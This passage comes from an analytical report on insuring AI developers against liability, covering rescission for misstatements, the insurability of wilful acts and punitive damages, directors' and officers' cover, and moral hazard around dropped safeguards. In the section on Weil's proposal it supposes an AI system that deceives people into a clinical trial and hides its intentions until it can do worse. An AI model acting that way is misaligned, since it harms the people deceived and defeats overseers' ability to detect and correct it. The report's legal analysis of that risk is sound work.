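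The act treats executives as knowing something if they suspected it and deliberately did not ask. But it preserves a rule that a company does not automatically share an employee's knowledge of a fraud against the company. If the head of testing faked results to deceive the board, that rule might spare the developer a finding that it lied. The insurer could still reduce the claim, because the statements were false and even an innocent breach gives the insurer a remedy.

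Illinois courts are tougher on innocent colleagues. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Illinois State Bar Ass'n Mutual Insurance Co. v. Law Office of Tuzzolino* (2015), a lawyer had allegedly mishandled a client's lawsuits, hidden this from the client, and offered him $670,000 to settle. Less than three months later, when renewing his two-partner firm's malpractice insurance, the lawyer answered "no" when asked whether anyone at the firm knew of a possible claim. His partner later learned about the problem and immediately reported it to the insurer. The court rescinded the policy for both partners.

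The policy treated the application as a separate agreement with each insured person, but this did not help the partner because each agreement still contained the false answer. Justice Kilbride dissented, warning that one person's misstatement could leave every lawyer at a large firm without cover and their clients unprotected. He preferred a 2003 New Jersey decision that protected an innocent partner. His point about clients applies equally to hospitals harmed by a developer's model.

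### Candor or silence?

The threat of rescission ought to make a developer careful about what it signs, but Britain's proportionate remedy is a weaker deterrent than it looks. The developer in the example paid 40 percent of the proper premium and received 40 percent of its claim, which left it roughly where it would have been if it had openly bought $120 million of cover for $20 million. That is a serious shortfall for a company that needed $300 million, but it isn't really a punishment. Most of the deterrent comes from the rule on deliberate and reckless breaches.

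Some policies may weaken the remedy further. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, gave its members a sample clause that lets the customer pay the missing premium instead of accepting a smaller payout. With that clause, the developer would pay another $30 million after the attack and collect the full $300 million. If no attack happened and the insurer never discovered the omission, the developer would have saved the $30 million. The clause is fair to a company that made an honest mistake, but it would give a careless company little reason to check its answers.

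Rescission could also make developers less open. A safety researcher's memo calling a test inadequate might benefit the public by getting the test fixed, but after a disaster the insurer could use it to prove that the company knew about the problem. Lawyers may therefore discourage such memos. Precise public claims about safeguards are also easier for an insurer to disprove than a promise of "appropriate" testing. The duty to make a reasonable search limits how much a British company gains from ignorance, but it doesn't stop the company from making vague promises.

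Duties to report while the insurance is in force have a similar drawback. A developer that fears cancellation might prefer to hide that it has weakened its safety policy and hope that nothing goes wrong, especially if it could not legally operate without insurance. A member of France's Assemblée nationale complained that, once one insurer cancels, the customer in practice cannot get insurance from another.

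An insurer could make it safer for a developer to report changes by promising not to cancel or rescind the policy over any change reported within 15 days, and to raise the premium only under a schedule agreed in advance. The insurer would keep the right to refuse claims over changes that the developer concealed. The developer could then openly weaken its safeguards for a known price, so the schedule would have to include large premium increases for dropping the most important ones.

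## Can deliberate misconduct and punitive damages be insured?

A developer can't buy cover for harm it causes on purpose. Insurers pool losses that their customers don't control, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* puts randomness first among its criteria for an insurable risk. Courts also refuse to enforce cover for deliberate harm because it would create moral hazard.

A developer that deliberately drops a safeguard rarely wants anyone to be hurt. Its insurance cover therefore depends on how the law treats an intentional act that causes unintended harm.

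### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Section 533 of California's insurance code frees an insurer from paying for a loss caused by the "wilful act of the insured", but not from paying for the insured's negligence. Courts read the section into every policy governed by California law, so a developer can't negotiate it away.

"Wilful" must mean more than "deliberate". Drivers who speed usually do so deliberately, and if that were enough to bar coverage, insurers would owe almost nothing. In *J. C. Penney Casualty Ins. Co. v. M. K.* (1991), the California Supreme Court therefore held that the section leaves negligent and even reckless acts insurable. The insured had sexually abused a neighbor's child. Before trial, the child and her mother dropped their claims of intentional wrongdoing and pursued only negligence, presumably to reach his insurance. The court based its decision on what he had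 done rather than on the negligence label, and the insurer owed nothing toward the $500,000 judgment.

According to The D&O Diary's *2023 Survey of Significant Decisions Involving California Section 533* (2024), courts generally apply the section when the insured meant to injure someone, did something inherently harmful, or knew that damage was highly probable or substantially certain. The third ground is the most likely to apply to a developer. A developer loses its cover if it goes ahead with a release knowing that an attack is almost certain to follow, but not if it knows only that an attack is possible, which is recklessness.

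Liability policies usually contain a similar exclusion of their own, for injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". The exclusion depends on what the insured itself expected, so a developer that carelessly failed to see the danger can still claim.

### When a business decision is not an accident

General liability policies usually also require an "accident", which may be harder for a developer to show. The Delaware judge who ruled in February 2026 that Meta's insurers didn't have to defend it applied California law on this point. Insurance Law Alert's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) explains that he asked whether the lawsuits alleged anything other than deliberate conduct and, if not, whether some unexpected, independent event had produced the harm. Meta had deliberately designed its platforms to hold children's attention, and he considered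 addiction a foreseeable result.

Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, object that a company could now lose its cover for a carelessly designed product just because designing is deliberate. They write for policyholders, but their objection is good, since liability insurance is meant to cover carelessness. They also think the ruling may apply only to products built to hold attention. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reported that Meta appealed in June.

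One precedent the judge relied on looks worse for AI developers than the Meta ruling. In 2025 a federal court in California held that a mass shooting was not an "unforeseen happening" that could restore cover for a company that marketed gun accessories. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack hospitals is in much the same position as the gunman. The developer's safety framework, which lists hacking as a danger, would also be good evidence that the developer foresaw the attack. Technology errors and omissions policies usually don't require an accident, but many of them exclude bodily injury.

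Some people suing OpenAI have alleged misconduct that its insurers could use to contest coverage. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had relaxed ChatGPT's safeguards on self-harm in the preceding months. TIME (2025) reported that this changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. Allan Brooks, who is suing over psychological harm, says in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that the harms were "neither an accident nor a coincidence" but resulted from an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing".

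If a court accepted those descriptions, the plaintiffs might win more money but lose access to OpenAI's insurance. That risk is sensible when suing a company as rich as OpenAI, but a plaintiff suing a small developer would do better to allege negligence.

### Which states let insurers pay punitive damages?

Compensatory damages repay the victim's losses, and courts may add punitive damages to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. American states differ on whether an insurer may pay punitive damages.

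California forbids insurance for deliberate misconduct and punitive damages. The California Supreme Court case *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Transamerica Ins. Co.* (1999) arose from a crash in which a truck's replacement windshield popped out and the driver was thrown through the opening and paralyzed. The installer, Solaglas, routinely sealed windshields with silicone, although the truck maker's manual and industry safety standards called for urethane. A jury awarded $5.1 million in compensatory damages and $1 million in punitive damages. Solaglas's insurers paid only the compensatory damages.

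PPG, which had bought Solaglas, sued one of the insurers for the $1 million, arguing that it should have settled the case before the verdict. The court rejected the claim by four votes to three. It reasoned that punitive damages would not punish anyone if the wrongdoer could pass them to an insurer, and through the insurer to the public. Justice Mosk, dissenting, accepted that insurers may not cover punitive damages directly, but warned that the ruling would tempt insurers to gamble at trial with their customers' money.

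Delaware allows insurance for punitive damages. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Whalen v. On-Deck, Inc* (1986), a weighted ring made for baseball bats flew off a softball bat and hit a man in the face. The jury awarded him about $154,000 in compensatory damages and $60,000 in punitive damages. The court found no public policy against insuring punitive damages and left any ban to the legislature. It added that an insured wrongdoer could still be punished "through higher insurance premiums or the loss of insurance altogether".

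The Delaware opinion records that 25 jurisdictions allowed insurance for punitive damages and 13 forbade it, but that count is now 40 years old. Coverage also depends on the policy's wording. In a drunk-driving case described in PropertyCasualty360's *Insurability of Punitive Damages* (2014), the court made the insurer pay punitive damages because the policy promised to pay "all sums" and excluded only intentional acts. Courts in Missouri and Minnesota have read policies more narrowly.

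OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the outcome could depend on which state's law governs its policy. The law of the state of incorporation will usually govern directors' policies, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). A general liability policy may be treated differently. Meta and its insurers agreed that California law governed theirs, even though their case was in a Delaware court.

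Large companies often try to settle in advance which law applies by including a "most favorable law" clause. Under such a clause, the court should apply the law of whichever connected place is most favorable to coverage, such as where the company is incorporated, where the insurer is based or where the jury made the award. A California court might still refuse to let a contract override the state's ban on insuring punitive damages. Some companies therefore buy a separate policy, known as a "punitive wrap", from an insurer in Bermuda. It pays the punitive damages that the American insurer legally can't. Disputes over these policies usually go to private arbitration abroad, so an American judge may never hear them.

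Settlements weaken the ban further, because most lawsuits end before a jury labels any of the money punitive. The California court conceded that a defendant who settles escapes that punishment.

### How would a court class a dropped safeguard?

In the earlier example, the developer deleted its hacking test in March, and criminals used the untested model to attack hospitals in June. Whether the law lets an insurer pay depends on what the developer knew and said when it deleted the test.

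Suppose first that managers approved the deletion in a memo, writing that the test delayed releases, rarely found anything, and overlapped with the company's monitoring of customers. If that judgment was unreasonable, the developer was negligent. Section 533 would not stop the insurer from paying its $27 million, and punitive damages would be unlikely. If the managers also predicted, say, five serious attacks a year across all the model's users, an insurer could argue that the developer knew harm was substantially certain. That argument would probably fail, because American law does not generally treat carmakers as intending the road deaths they can predict.

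If managers instead deleted the test over the security team's written objections, a jury could find that they consciously disregarded a serious risk. That resembles the windshield case, so in California the insurer would pay the compensatory damages and the developer would pay any punitive damages. In Delaware the insurer might pay both. Coverage also depends on what the warning said. Ignoring "somebody could misuse this" suggests recklessness, while ignoring "criminals are testing this method now and will succeed within days" comes close to the level of knowledge that rules out coverage.

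A developer that deleted the test but told the public it was still running could face fraud claims. A customer that bought access to the model because of the false statement would have such a claim, and the law firm Blank Rome lists fraud among the typical conduct that section 533 leaves uninsured. The hospitals probably never read the statement, and the release itself hurt them, so their claim could still be insured. But the lie would make a jury more willing to award them punitive damages. If the attorney general sued for false advertising or unfair competition, section 533.5 of the insurance code, reproduced by Justia, would forbid any insurer to pay the resulting fines or restitution. Delaware is more lenient here too. Its Supreme Court held in 2021 that a directors' insurer had to pay for losses arising from fraud, though directors' policies often have their own conduct exclusions.

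The law therefore removes cover only for extreme behavior, so a developer that weakens its framework after an orderly internal review usually keeps its insurance unless the policy contains an adherence condition.

### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to use punitive damages for a different purpose. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes an argument that can be set out in five steps:

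1. A company takes proper care only if it expects to pay for the harm it risks causing.
2. Some AI disasters would be too large to pay for. A million deaths would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, and after human extinction nobody could sue.
3. Ordinary damages therefore give developers too little reason to prevent the worst disasters.
4. Some of the faults that could cause a disaster will also cause smaller harms, for which a developer can pay.
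5. Courts should use those smaller cases to charge the developer for the larger risk it took when it trained or released the model.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and deceives people into taking part. Some suffer side effects and sue. Compensatory damages would pay for the side effects. Punitive damages would charge for the risk that a system willing to deceive people would have hidden its intentions until it could do something much worse.

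Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

punitive award = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the uncompensable harm a reasonable person would have expected at the time of release, CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the model. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

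Suppose the untested model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so N, the expected harm, is $1 billion. The hospitals suffered $30 million of an expected $100 million in compensable harm. They receive $300 million in punitive damages if their injury is as closely tied to the larger risk as the average injury is, and $60 million if it is only a fifth as closely tied.

Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the model actually did, but developers would then pay too little. Suppose only one such release in ten leads to a lawsuit. The developer would pay the full $1 billion a tenth of the time, so it would expect to pay $100 million for a risk worth $1 billion. Courts would have to make the awards ten times larger to correct this.

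### Objections to the proposal

The scheme works only if smaller accidents happen much more often than catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 "warning shots" for each catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount. If that amount were $300 million, reportedly the most coverage OpenAI has, the limit would be $300 billion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, it would be $3 billion, far below what OpenAI calls severe harm. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the scheme fails for risks that give no warning.

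A developer could also suppress the warning shots without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training a model not to commit small, visible frauds. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and relies on the EP term to discourage it. That would work only if developers trusted future juries to estimate EP sensibly. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to be ad hoc and erratic, and suspects that developers would consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety. Trout would instead have developers pay the government a risk-based fee before each training run.

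The US Constitution also limits punitive awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be lawful, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, the limit might be an equal amount. The hospitals' $300 million is ten times their compensatory damages. If the risk were a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, with each life valued at $10 million, N would be $80 billion. The hospitals' award would then be $24 billion, or 800 times their compensatory damages.

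Lower courts apply the ratio flexibly when losses are tiny. The law firm White and Williams describes a Delaware case in which a jury awarded $500,000 on losses of $28.22, and the judge found no "fixed standard" in the state's earlier decisions. Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) may be a more basic obstacle for Weil. In that case, the Supreme Court barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and Weil's award is almost entirely for risks to such people.

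Punitive damages in California also require proof that the defendant meant to injure someone or despicably disregarded other people's safety. Weil's formula bases them on how much risk the developer created, so a careful developer could owe a large sum. California would have to pass a new statute to allow that.

### Who should bear the award?

If insurers could pay Weil's punitive awards, the developer would bear the cost mainly through higher premiums, as the Delaware court suggested. If its annual premium rose by $1 million after a $300 million award, the insurer would need 300 years to recover the money. The awards would therefore deter the developer only if the insurer had priced the risk accurately in advance. However, the insurer would also have a strong reason to ask about catastrophic risks and to write an adherence condition. Where the law forbids insurers to pay punitive damages,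 such a condition protects them only against the much smaller compensatory claims.

Weil seems to expect insurers to pay, since he measures the scheme's reach by what is insurable. He also supports insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

If the awards can't be insured, the developer must pay them itself, which deters a rich company. Meta agreed to a $12.1 billion settlement with American states in August 2026 (State of Delaware News, *AG Jennings announces largest Big Tech settlement in history*, 2026), six months after the court freed its insurers from defending it in related lawsuits. But a smaller developer could lack the assets to pay an award of $300 million, let alone $24 billion.

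Whether the victims recover their losses depends on which damages are uninsured. If the hospitals collect $30 million in compensatory damages but none of the punitive award, they are still made whole. If section 533 applies, the insurer doesn't pay the compensatory damages either. This punishes the developer most severely, but if the developer has only $10 million, the hospitals lose at least $20 million.

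A legislature could avoid some of this conflict by requiring the insurer to pay the victims' compensatory damages and letting it recover the money from a developer that acted wilfully. British car insurers already do something similar when a driver's policy would not otherwise cover the victim. Because the insurer would bear the loss if the developer could not repay it, the insurer would have a reason to check the developer's safeguards, or to refuse to insure a poorly funded developer.

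## Does directors' insurance punish failures of safety oversight?

A hospital can sue a developer only after an attack, but the developer's shareholders can sue as soon as its share price falls on news that it misled them about safety, and they can name the directors personally. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays for most such suits. Over the past twenty years, D&O insurers have usually paid for failures of oversight and done little to prevent them, which gives little reason to expect that they would hold a developer to its safety framework.

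### How a safety failure becomes a claim against directors

In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors have a duty to oversee the company, known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore the problems it reveals. The plaintiff has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just carelessly.

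In these "derivative" suits, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholder must first show that too few directors could judge the matter impartially. For two decades, judges dismissed most Caremark suits before trial.

The duty became a more serious threat after three people died from listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) described the shareholder's allegations. Inspectors had repeatedly found faults at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and the company recorded ten positive listeria tests in 2014. Managers knew about the tests, but the minutes of that year's board meetings never mention listeria. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report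 on it.

A lower court had dismissed the case, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder's actual complaint was that they worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because food safety was central to a company that sold only ice cream, and the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no effort to monitor it. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not help the directors, because rules for running a factory do not ensure that the board hears about safety problems. The case settled in 2020 for $60 million.

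A frontier developer also depends heavily on the safety of one kind of product. If its board never saw the results of dangerous-capability tests, the directors could be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. But if the board debated the results and approved a weaker framework anyway, a Caremark suit would probably fail, since judges rarely second-guess an informed decision. The directors would take a greater risk by leaving the framework in place and knowingly letting the company ignore it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly let it break the law.

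Investors can also sue over misleading statements, usually under a federal rule known as Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company made an important false statement knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money when the truth came out. The government can bring similar actions. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $200 million over claims that, after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. Its former chief executive agreed to pay $1 million.

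### What the insurance pays for

A listed company's D&O policy usually combines three kinds of cover, which Baker and Griffith (2007), in *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, describe:

| Cover | What it pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | Directors' and officers' losses that the company cannot pay for them | Directors settle a Caremark suit |
| Side B | The company's costs when it does pay for its directors | The company pays the chief executive's lawyers |
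| Side C | The company's own losses when shareholders sue it | Investors sue the developer over a false safety statement |

Side A matters most in a Caremark suit. Delaware does not let a company pay its directors' share of a derivative settlement, because the company would be paying itself. Without insurance, the directors would have to pay their share themselves.

D&O policies exclude deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit. But these conduct exclusions usually apply only once a court has established the misconduct in a final ruling that can no longer be appealed. Until then, the insurer pays the defense costs. If the parties settle, there is no such ruling, so the exclusions usually don't apply.

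Almost everyone involved therefore has a reason to settle. The directors avoid the risk of paying out of their own pockets, and the shareholders' lawyers avoid a finding of fraud that would end the insurance coverage. An insurer might gain from a final finding of fraud, but if it blocks a reasonable settlement and the directors then lose at trial, it may owe more than the policy limit. Baker and Griffith cite an estimate that about 96 percent of securities class action settlements fall within the usual amount of insurance. They also cite 2006 research that found only one case since 1980 in which outside directors (those who are not also managers) paid anything themselves after a trial.

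Settling can preserve cover even after a trial has gone badly. In RSUI v Murdock, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed insurance for fraud in 2021. A judge had already found that the chief executive of the food company Dole and a colleague cheated shareholders when the chief executive took the company private, and had held the two men liable for about $148 million. They settled before the judge entered a final judgment, so the exclusion did not apply, and RSUI, one of the insurers, had to pay. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Courts Issue Important D&O Insurance Decisions* warns that some insurers may now rush to sue in states that forbid cover for fraud.

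An insurer could write a stricter exclusion that applied whenever the evidence showed that directors had knowingly abandoned a safeguard. Directors would resist it, because they buy the insurance partly so that an unproven accusation cannot ruin them.

### The Boeing settlement

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders led by New York State's pension fund and a Colorado fund for police and firefighters then sued Boeing's directors and officers. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's leaders had dismantled its safety-engineering culture in favor of "a financial-engineering corporate culture", and that the directors had failed to monitor the safety of its planes, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms that represented them. In September 2021 a Delaware judge let the claim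 against the directors proceed. The court treated the first crash as a "red flag" that the board should have heeded, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement*.

Two months later the parties agreed to settle for $237.5 million, and D&O insurance paid all of it, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the money went to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, so the company received at least $207.8 million from insurance it had bought. The victims' families got nothing from this settlement. Insurers also paid Wells Fargo $240 million in a similar suit over the bank's sales tactics, according to Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit*.

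Boeing also agreed to change how it was run. It would:

- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three directors with such a background
- write into its bylaws that different people must hold the posts of chief executive and chair
- have its chief safety and compliance officers report to the board's safety committee
- run an ombudsperson program for at least five years, so that employees could raise safety concerns
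- report publicly each year on its safety improvements

An AI developer could adopt close equivalents of most of these measures. However, the shareholders and their lawyers negotiated the measures, and the insurers are known only to have contributed money. The effect of the changes is also unclear. In January 2024, nearly two years after the judge approved the settlement, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place.

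A similar suit might be harder to bring today. The Boeing shareholders built their case on thousands of internal documents, including emails, which Delaware law let them demand. Delaware has since limited such demands mostly to formal records, which in practice rules out emails and texts, according to Seaman and Hernandez (2026), in *D&O Liability and Coverage*. The most revealing evidence in a dispute over an AI developer's safeguards might well be a researcher's message to a manager.

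### The missing monitor

Law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith studied what D&O insurers did to protect themselves from badly run companies. Between late 2004 and early 2006 they interviewed 41 people in the business: 21 underwriters from 14 insurers, six brokers, four claims specialists, four risk managers who bought the insurance for listed companies, three actuaries and three lawyers who advised buyers. The sample wasn't random, but the market was small, and AIG and Chubb together sold more than half of the primary cover.

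Underwriters of directors' insurance said they looked closely at how a company was governed before setting a price. They cared more about "culture" and "character" than about formal arrangements such as board structure. If this makes badly run firms pay more for cover, the law still deters misconduct to some extent, even though insurers pay the settlements.

Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, report that directors' insurers did not monitor companies' governance while the policies ran, and did not control the cost of defending claims. They attribute this partly to the buyers. Managers choose the insurance, which shareholders ultimately pay for, and managers have little desire to be supervised by an insurer.

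The D&O Diary's *Why Aren't D&O Insurers Better Corporate Governance Monitors?* (2006) is a rare account by someone who had run a D&O insurance business founded on the idea that helping customers prevent losses would attract them. It failed, partly because companies would not do extra work for an insurer if even one competitor offered the same cover without it. Some of their lawyers suspected that the advice was a ruse to deny claims later. The advice also had less certain benefits than a sprinkler system, since a well-run company can still get sued.

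The author doubted that prices had much effect either, because a company's size and industry usually affected the price more than its governance did, and the price differences were too small for managers to care about. Similarly, *Failed Governance* (2018), a commentary on Baker and Griffith's later book, interprets their findings as showing that premiums do not actually vary with risk. Underwriters who try to charge badly run companies more may lose the business to a cheaper rival.

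He rejected the professors' view that D&O insurance creates moral hazard. In his experience, managers feared regulators and disgrace, which insurance could not remove, and did not think about their policies before acting. His view of managers is at least well informed and may be right, but it also weakens the case for adherence conditions, because managers who never think about their insurance will not keep a safeguard to protect their coverage.

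In *Changing Guards*, Verstein (2022) argues that insurers are indifferent partly because they expect to recover their losses from the same customer in later years. An insurer that pays $50 million and then charges an extra $10 million a year for five years has acted more like a lender and, ignoring interest, has lost nothing. Verstein would require companies to change D&O insurers periodically, so that an insurer could not count on those later premiums and would have more reason to look for problems in advance.

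Refusing cover is a stronger threat, since few outsiders would join a large company's board without it. But a rich founder can replace an insurer. Tesla did not renew its directors' and officers' policy for 2019–20, saying that insurers had quoted disproportionately high premiums, and Elon Musk agreed to provide similar cover personally for a year. The insurers may have judged the risk sensibly, but the directors then depended for their protection on the chief executive they were supposed to oversee.

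Drawing on interviews with insurance experts, Miazad (2024) finds that D&O insurers are beginning to monitor how companies govern climate risk. She attributes this to climate change threatening the insurance industry's own finances, unlike ordinary mismanagement at one company. A catastrophic AI failure could pose a similar threat, but insurers already have large weather losses to study, while AI losses are still mostly hypothetical.

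### Would a D&O insurer object to a weaker framework?

Suppose the developer that deleted its hacking test is listed on the stock market and worth $500 billion. It deletes the test secretly in March, and when it releases the new model in April, it falsely tells investors that outsiders have tested it. In May, a month before the attack on the hospitals, a newspaper reveals that the statement was false, and the shares fall by 4 percent, or $20 billion. Investors who bought after the statement hold 5 percent of the shares, so they lose about $1 billion. They can sue at once, and the D&O insurer must start paying for lawyers before the general liability insurer has any claim.

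If the developer had instead announced the deletion in March, investors would have no false statement to sue over. They might even welcome faster releases. The general liability insurer would be no better off, because the criminals could misuse the untested model either way.

A directors' and officers' (D&O) insurer has more reason than a general liability insurer to care whether a developer's practice matches its public promises, but less reason to care whether those promises are any good. It might even prefer a vague safety framework, since courts often dismiss claims over general assurances such as "safety is our priority". If all D&O insurers behaved this way, the developers they insure would become more honest about weakening their safeguards but no less likely to weaken them.

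Going public makes a company more vulnerable to lawsuits over its safety claims. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. Federal law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. Describing safeguards in a document like Anthropic's October prospectus is therefore riskier for the company than publishing the same words on its website. Seaman and Hernandez warn that companies that call themselves safe without a solid compliance system may face such claims. They count 13 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, though many of these accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI can do.

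Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This legal form requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and they need 2 percent of the shares. In a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less than 2 percent, so listing would let many more investors sue. But directors satisfy the duty with almost any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve, and unless the company's charter says otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith. A D&O insurer would therefore expect few large payouts from these suits.

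The insurer may also have excluded AI altogether. Berkley's AI exclusion, for instance, extends to a company's statements about AI. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh point out in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* that older exclusions for professional services can also remove cover for shareholder suits that follow an AI failure, and that exclusions for bodily injury can cause problems too. But Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* argues that courts may reject an exclusion that would "swallow" the cover the customer paid for. Many D&O policies still have no AI exclusion, according to Seaman and Hernandez.

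An insurer that wanted to influence directors could make them bear part of any loss. German law requires this when a stock corporation buys D&O insurance for its executives. Each executive must bear at least 10 percent of any loss, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual salary. The rule has a large gap because executives may buy separate insurance to cover their share.

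## Does insurance make developers less careful, and can conditions offset that?

Directors' insurers mostly pay for failures of oversight without preventing them. Any liability insurance can also create moral hazard by making the insured less careful. Requiring a developer to adhere to its safety policy as a condition of cover might offset this. The size of the effect depends on what the safeguard costs, how much harm it prevents, how reliably the insurer enforces the condition and how much the developer has to lose.

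### One safeguard under different policies

Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, separated insurers that can observe how careful a customer is from insurers that can't. A simple version of the problem shows why this matters. A safeguard costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from p to r. An accident costs L. An uninsured developer that wants to minimize its average costs keeps the safeguard if:

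C < (p − r) × L

Suppose the safeguard costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim from 4 percent to 1 percent. The developer's expected loss is $80 million a year without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The developer spends $40 million to reduce its expected loss by $60 million, so it keeps the safeguard, as long as it could pay the claim.

Now suppose an insurer covers every loss in full, for a premium that stays the same whatever the developer does. The developer would still have to pay for the safeguard, but the insurer would get the $60 million saving, so the developer drops the safeguard.

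This hurts the developer too. An insurer that expects the developer to drop the safeguard has to charge at least $80 million to break even. If the developer could convince the insurer that it would keep the safeguard, it could pay a $20 million premium plus $40 million for the safeguard, or $60 million in total. A developer might therefore want an adherence condition out of self-interest, because the condition makes its promise believable.

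An insurer that can observe the safeguard could simply charge $20 million with it and $80 million without it. An insurer that can't observe it reliably can still threaten to refuse claims. If dropping the safeguard forfeits cover with probability q, the developer keeps it when:

C < q × p × L

In the example, the expected uncovered loss is $80 million times q, so the developer keeps the safeguard only if q is more than 50 percent. If the insurer has an 80 percent chance of discovering the lapse, an 80 percent chance of then enforcing the condition and a 75 percent chance of winning the dispute, q is 48 percent and the developer drops the safeguard.

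| Developer's position | Expected yearly gain from keeping the safeguard | Does it spend the $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $2 billion | $60 million | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| Full cover, premium reflects the safeguard | $60 million | Yes |
| Full cover, 48 percent chance of forfeiture | $38.4 million | No |
| Full cover, certain forfeiture | $80 million | Yes |
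| Full cover, certain forfeiture, only $500 million in assets | $20 million | No |

If forfeiture is certain, the developer has a stronger incentive to adopt the safeguard than it would with no insurance, because without the safeguard it would also lose cover for accidents that the safeguard could not have prevented. It would even spend $70 million on a safeguard that prevents $60 million of expected harm. A condition that applies only to losses the safeguard would have prevented avoids this overspending, but the expected uncovered loss is then $60 million times q, so q has to be more than two thirds.

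The last row shows that a developer's assets limit the effect of any threat to withdraw cover. A developer with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, and 4 percent of $500 million is $20 million. Even if forfeiture is certain, the developer needs more than $1 billion in assets before the safeguard is worth its cost.

A higher premium can influence this poorer developer because it has to pay the premium before any accident. If it had to buy full cover, it would keep the safeguard, which lowers the premium from $80 million to $20 million. But it wouldn't buy the cover voluntarily, because even with the safeguard it would be paying $20 million to avoid an expected loss of only $5 million. The rest of the benefit would go to its victims.

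Actual limits are much lower; OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million in coverage. With that limit, a developer would bear $1.7 billion of a $2 billion loss itself. Even with a flat premium, the safeguard would save it $51 million a year, so it would keep the safeguard. If it were certain to forfeit its coverage for dropping the safeguard, that would add only $12 million to the incentive. At today's limits, insurance probably does little to make a rich developer careless.

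Insurers can also reduce moral hazard by leaving part of the loss with the customer. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) explains that if the customer's care changes only the chance of an accident, the best contract has a retention. If care changes only how bad the accident is, the best contract covers small losses fully and larger ones in part. Testing a model before release mostly affects the chance of an attack, while monitoring its users can also limit the damage, so a developer's insurer might want both features. In the example, though, the retention would have to exceed $1.33 billion to make the developer keep the safeguard, which would leave the developer with little insurance.

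### When could insurance make a developer safer?

In the analysis so far, an uninsured developer that can pay for the harm it causes makes the right choice, so insurance could not improve on it. Trout built a framework around this point in 2025. Moral hazard grows with the policy limit, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses, such as inspections, conditions and risk-based prices, counteract it. Insurance reduces harm only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which is most likely where the customer's incentives were already distorted.

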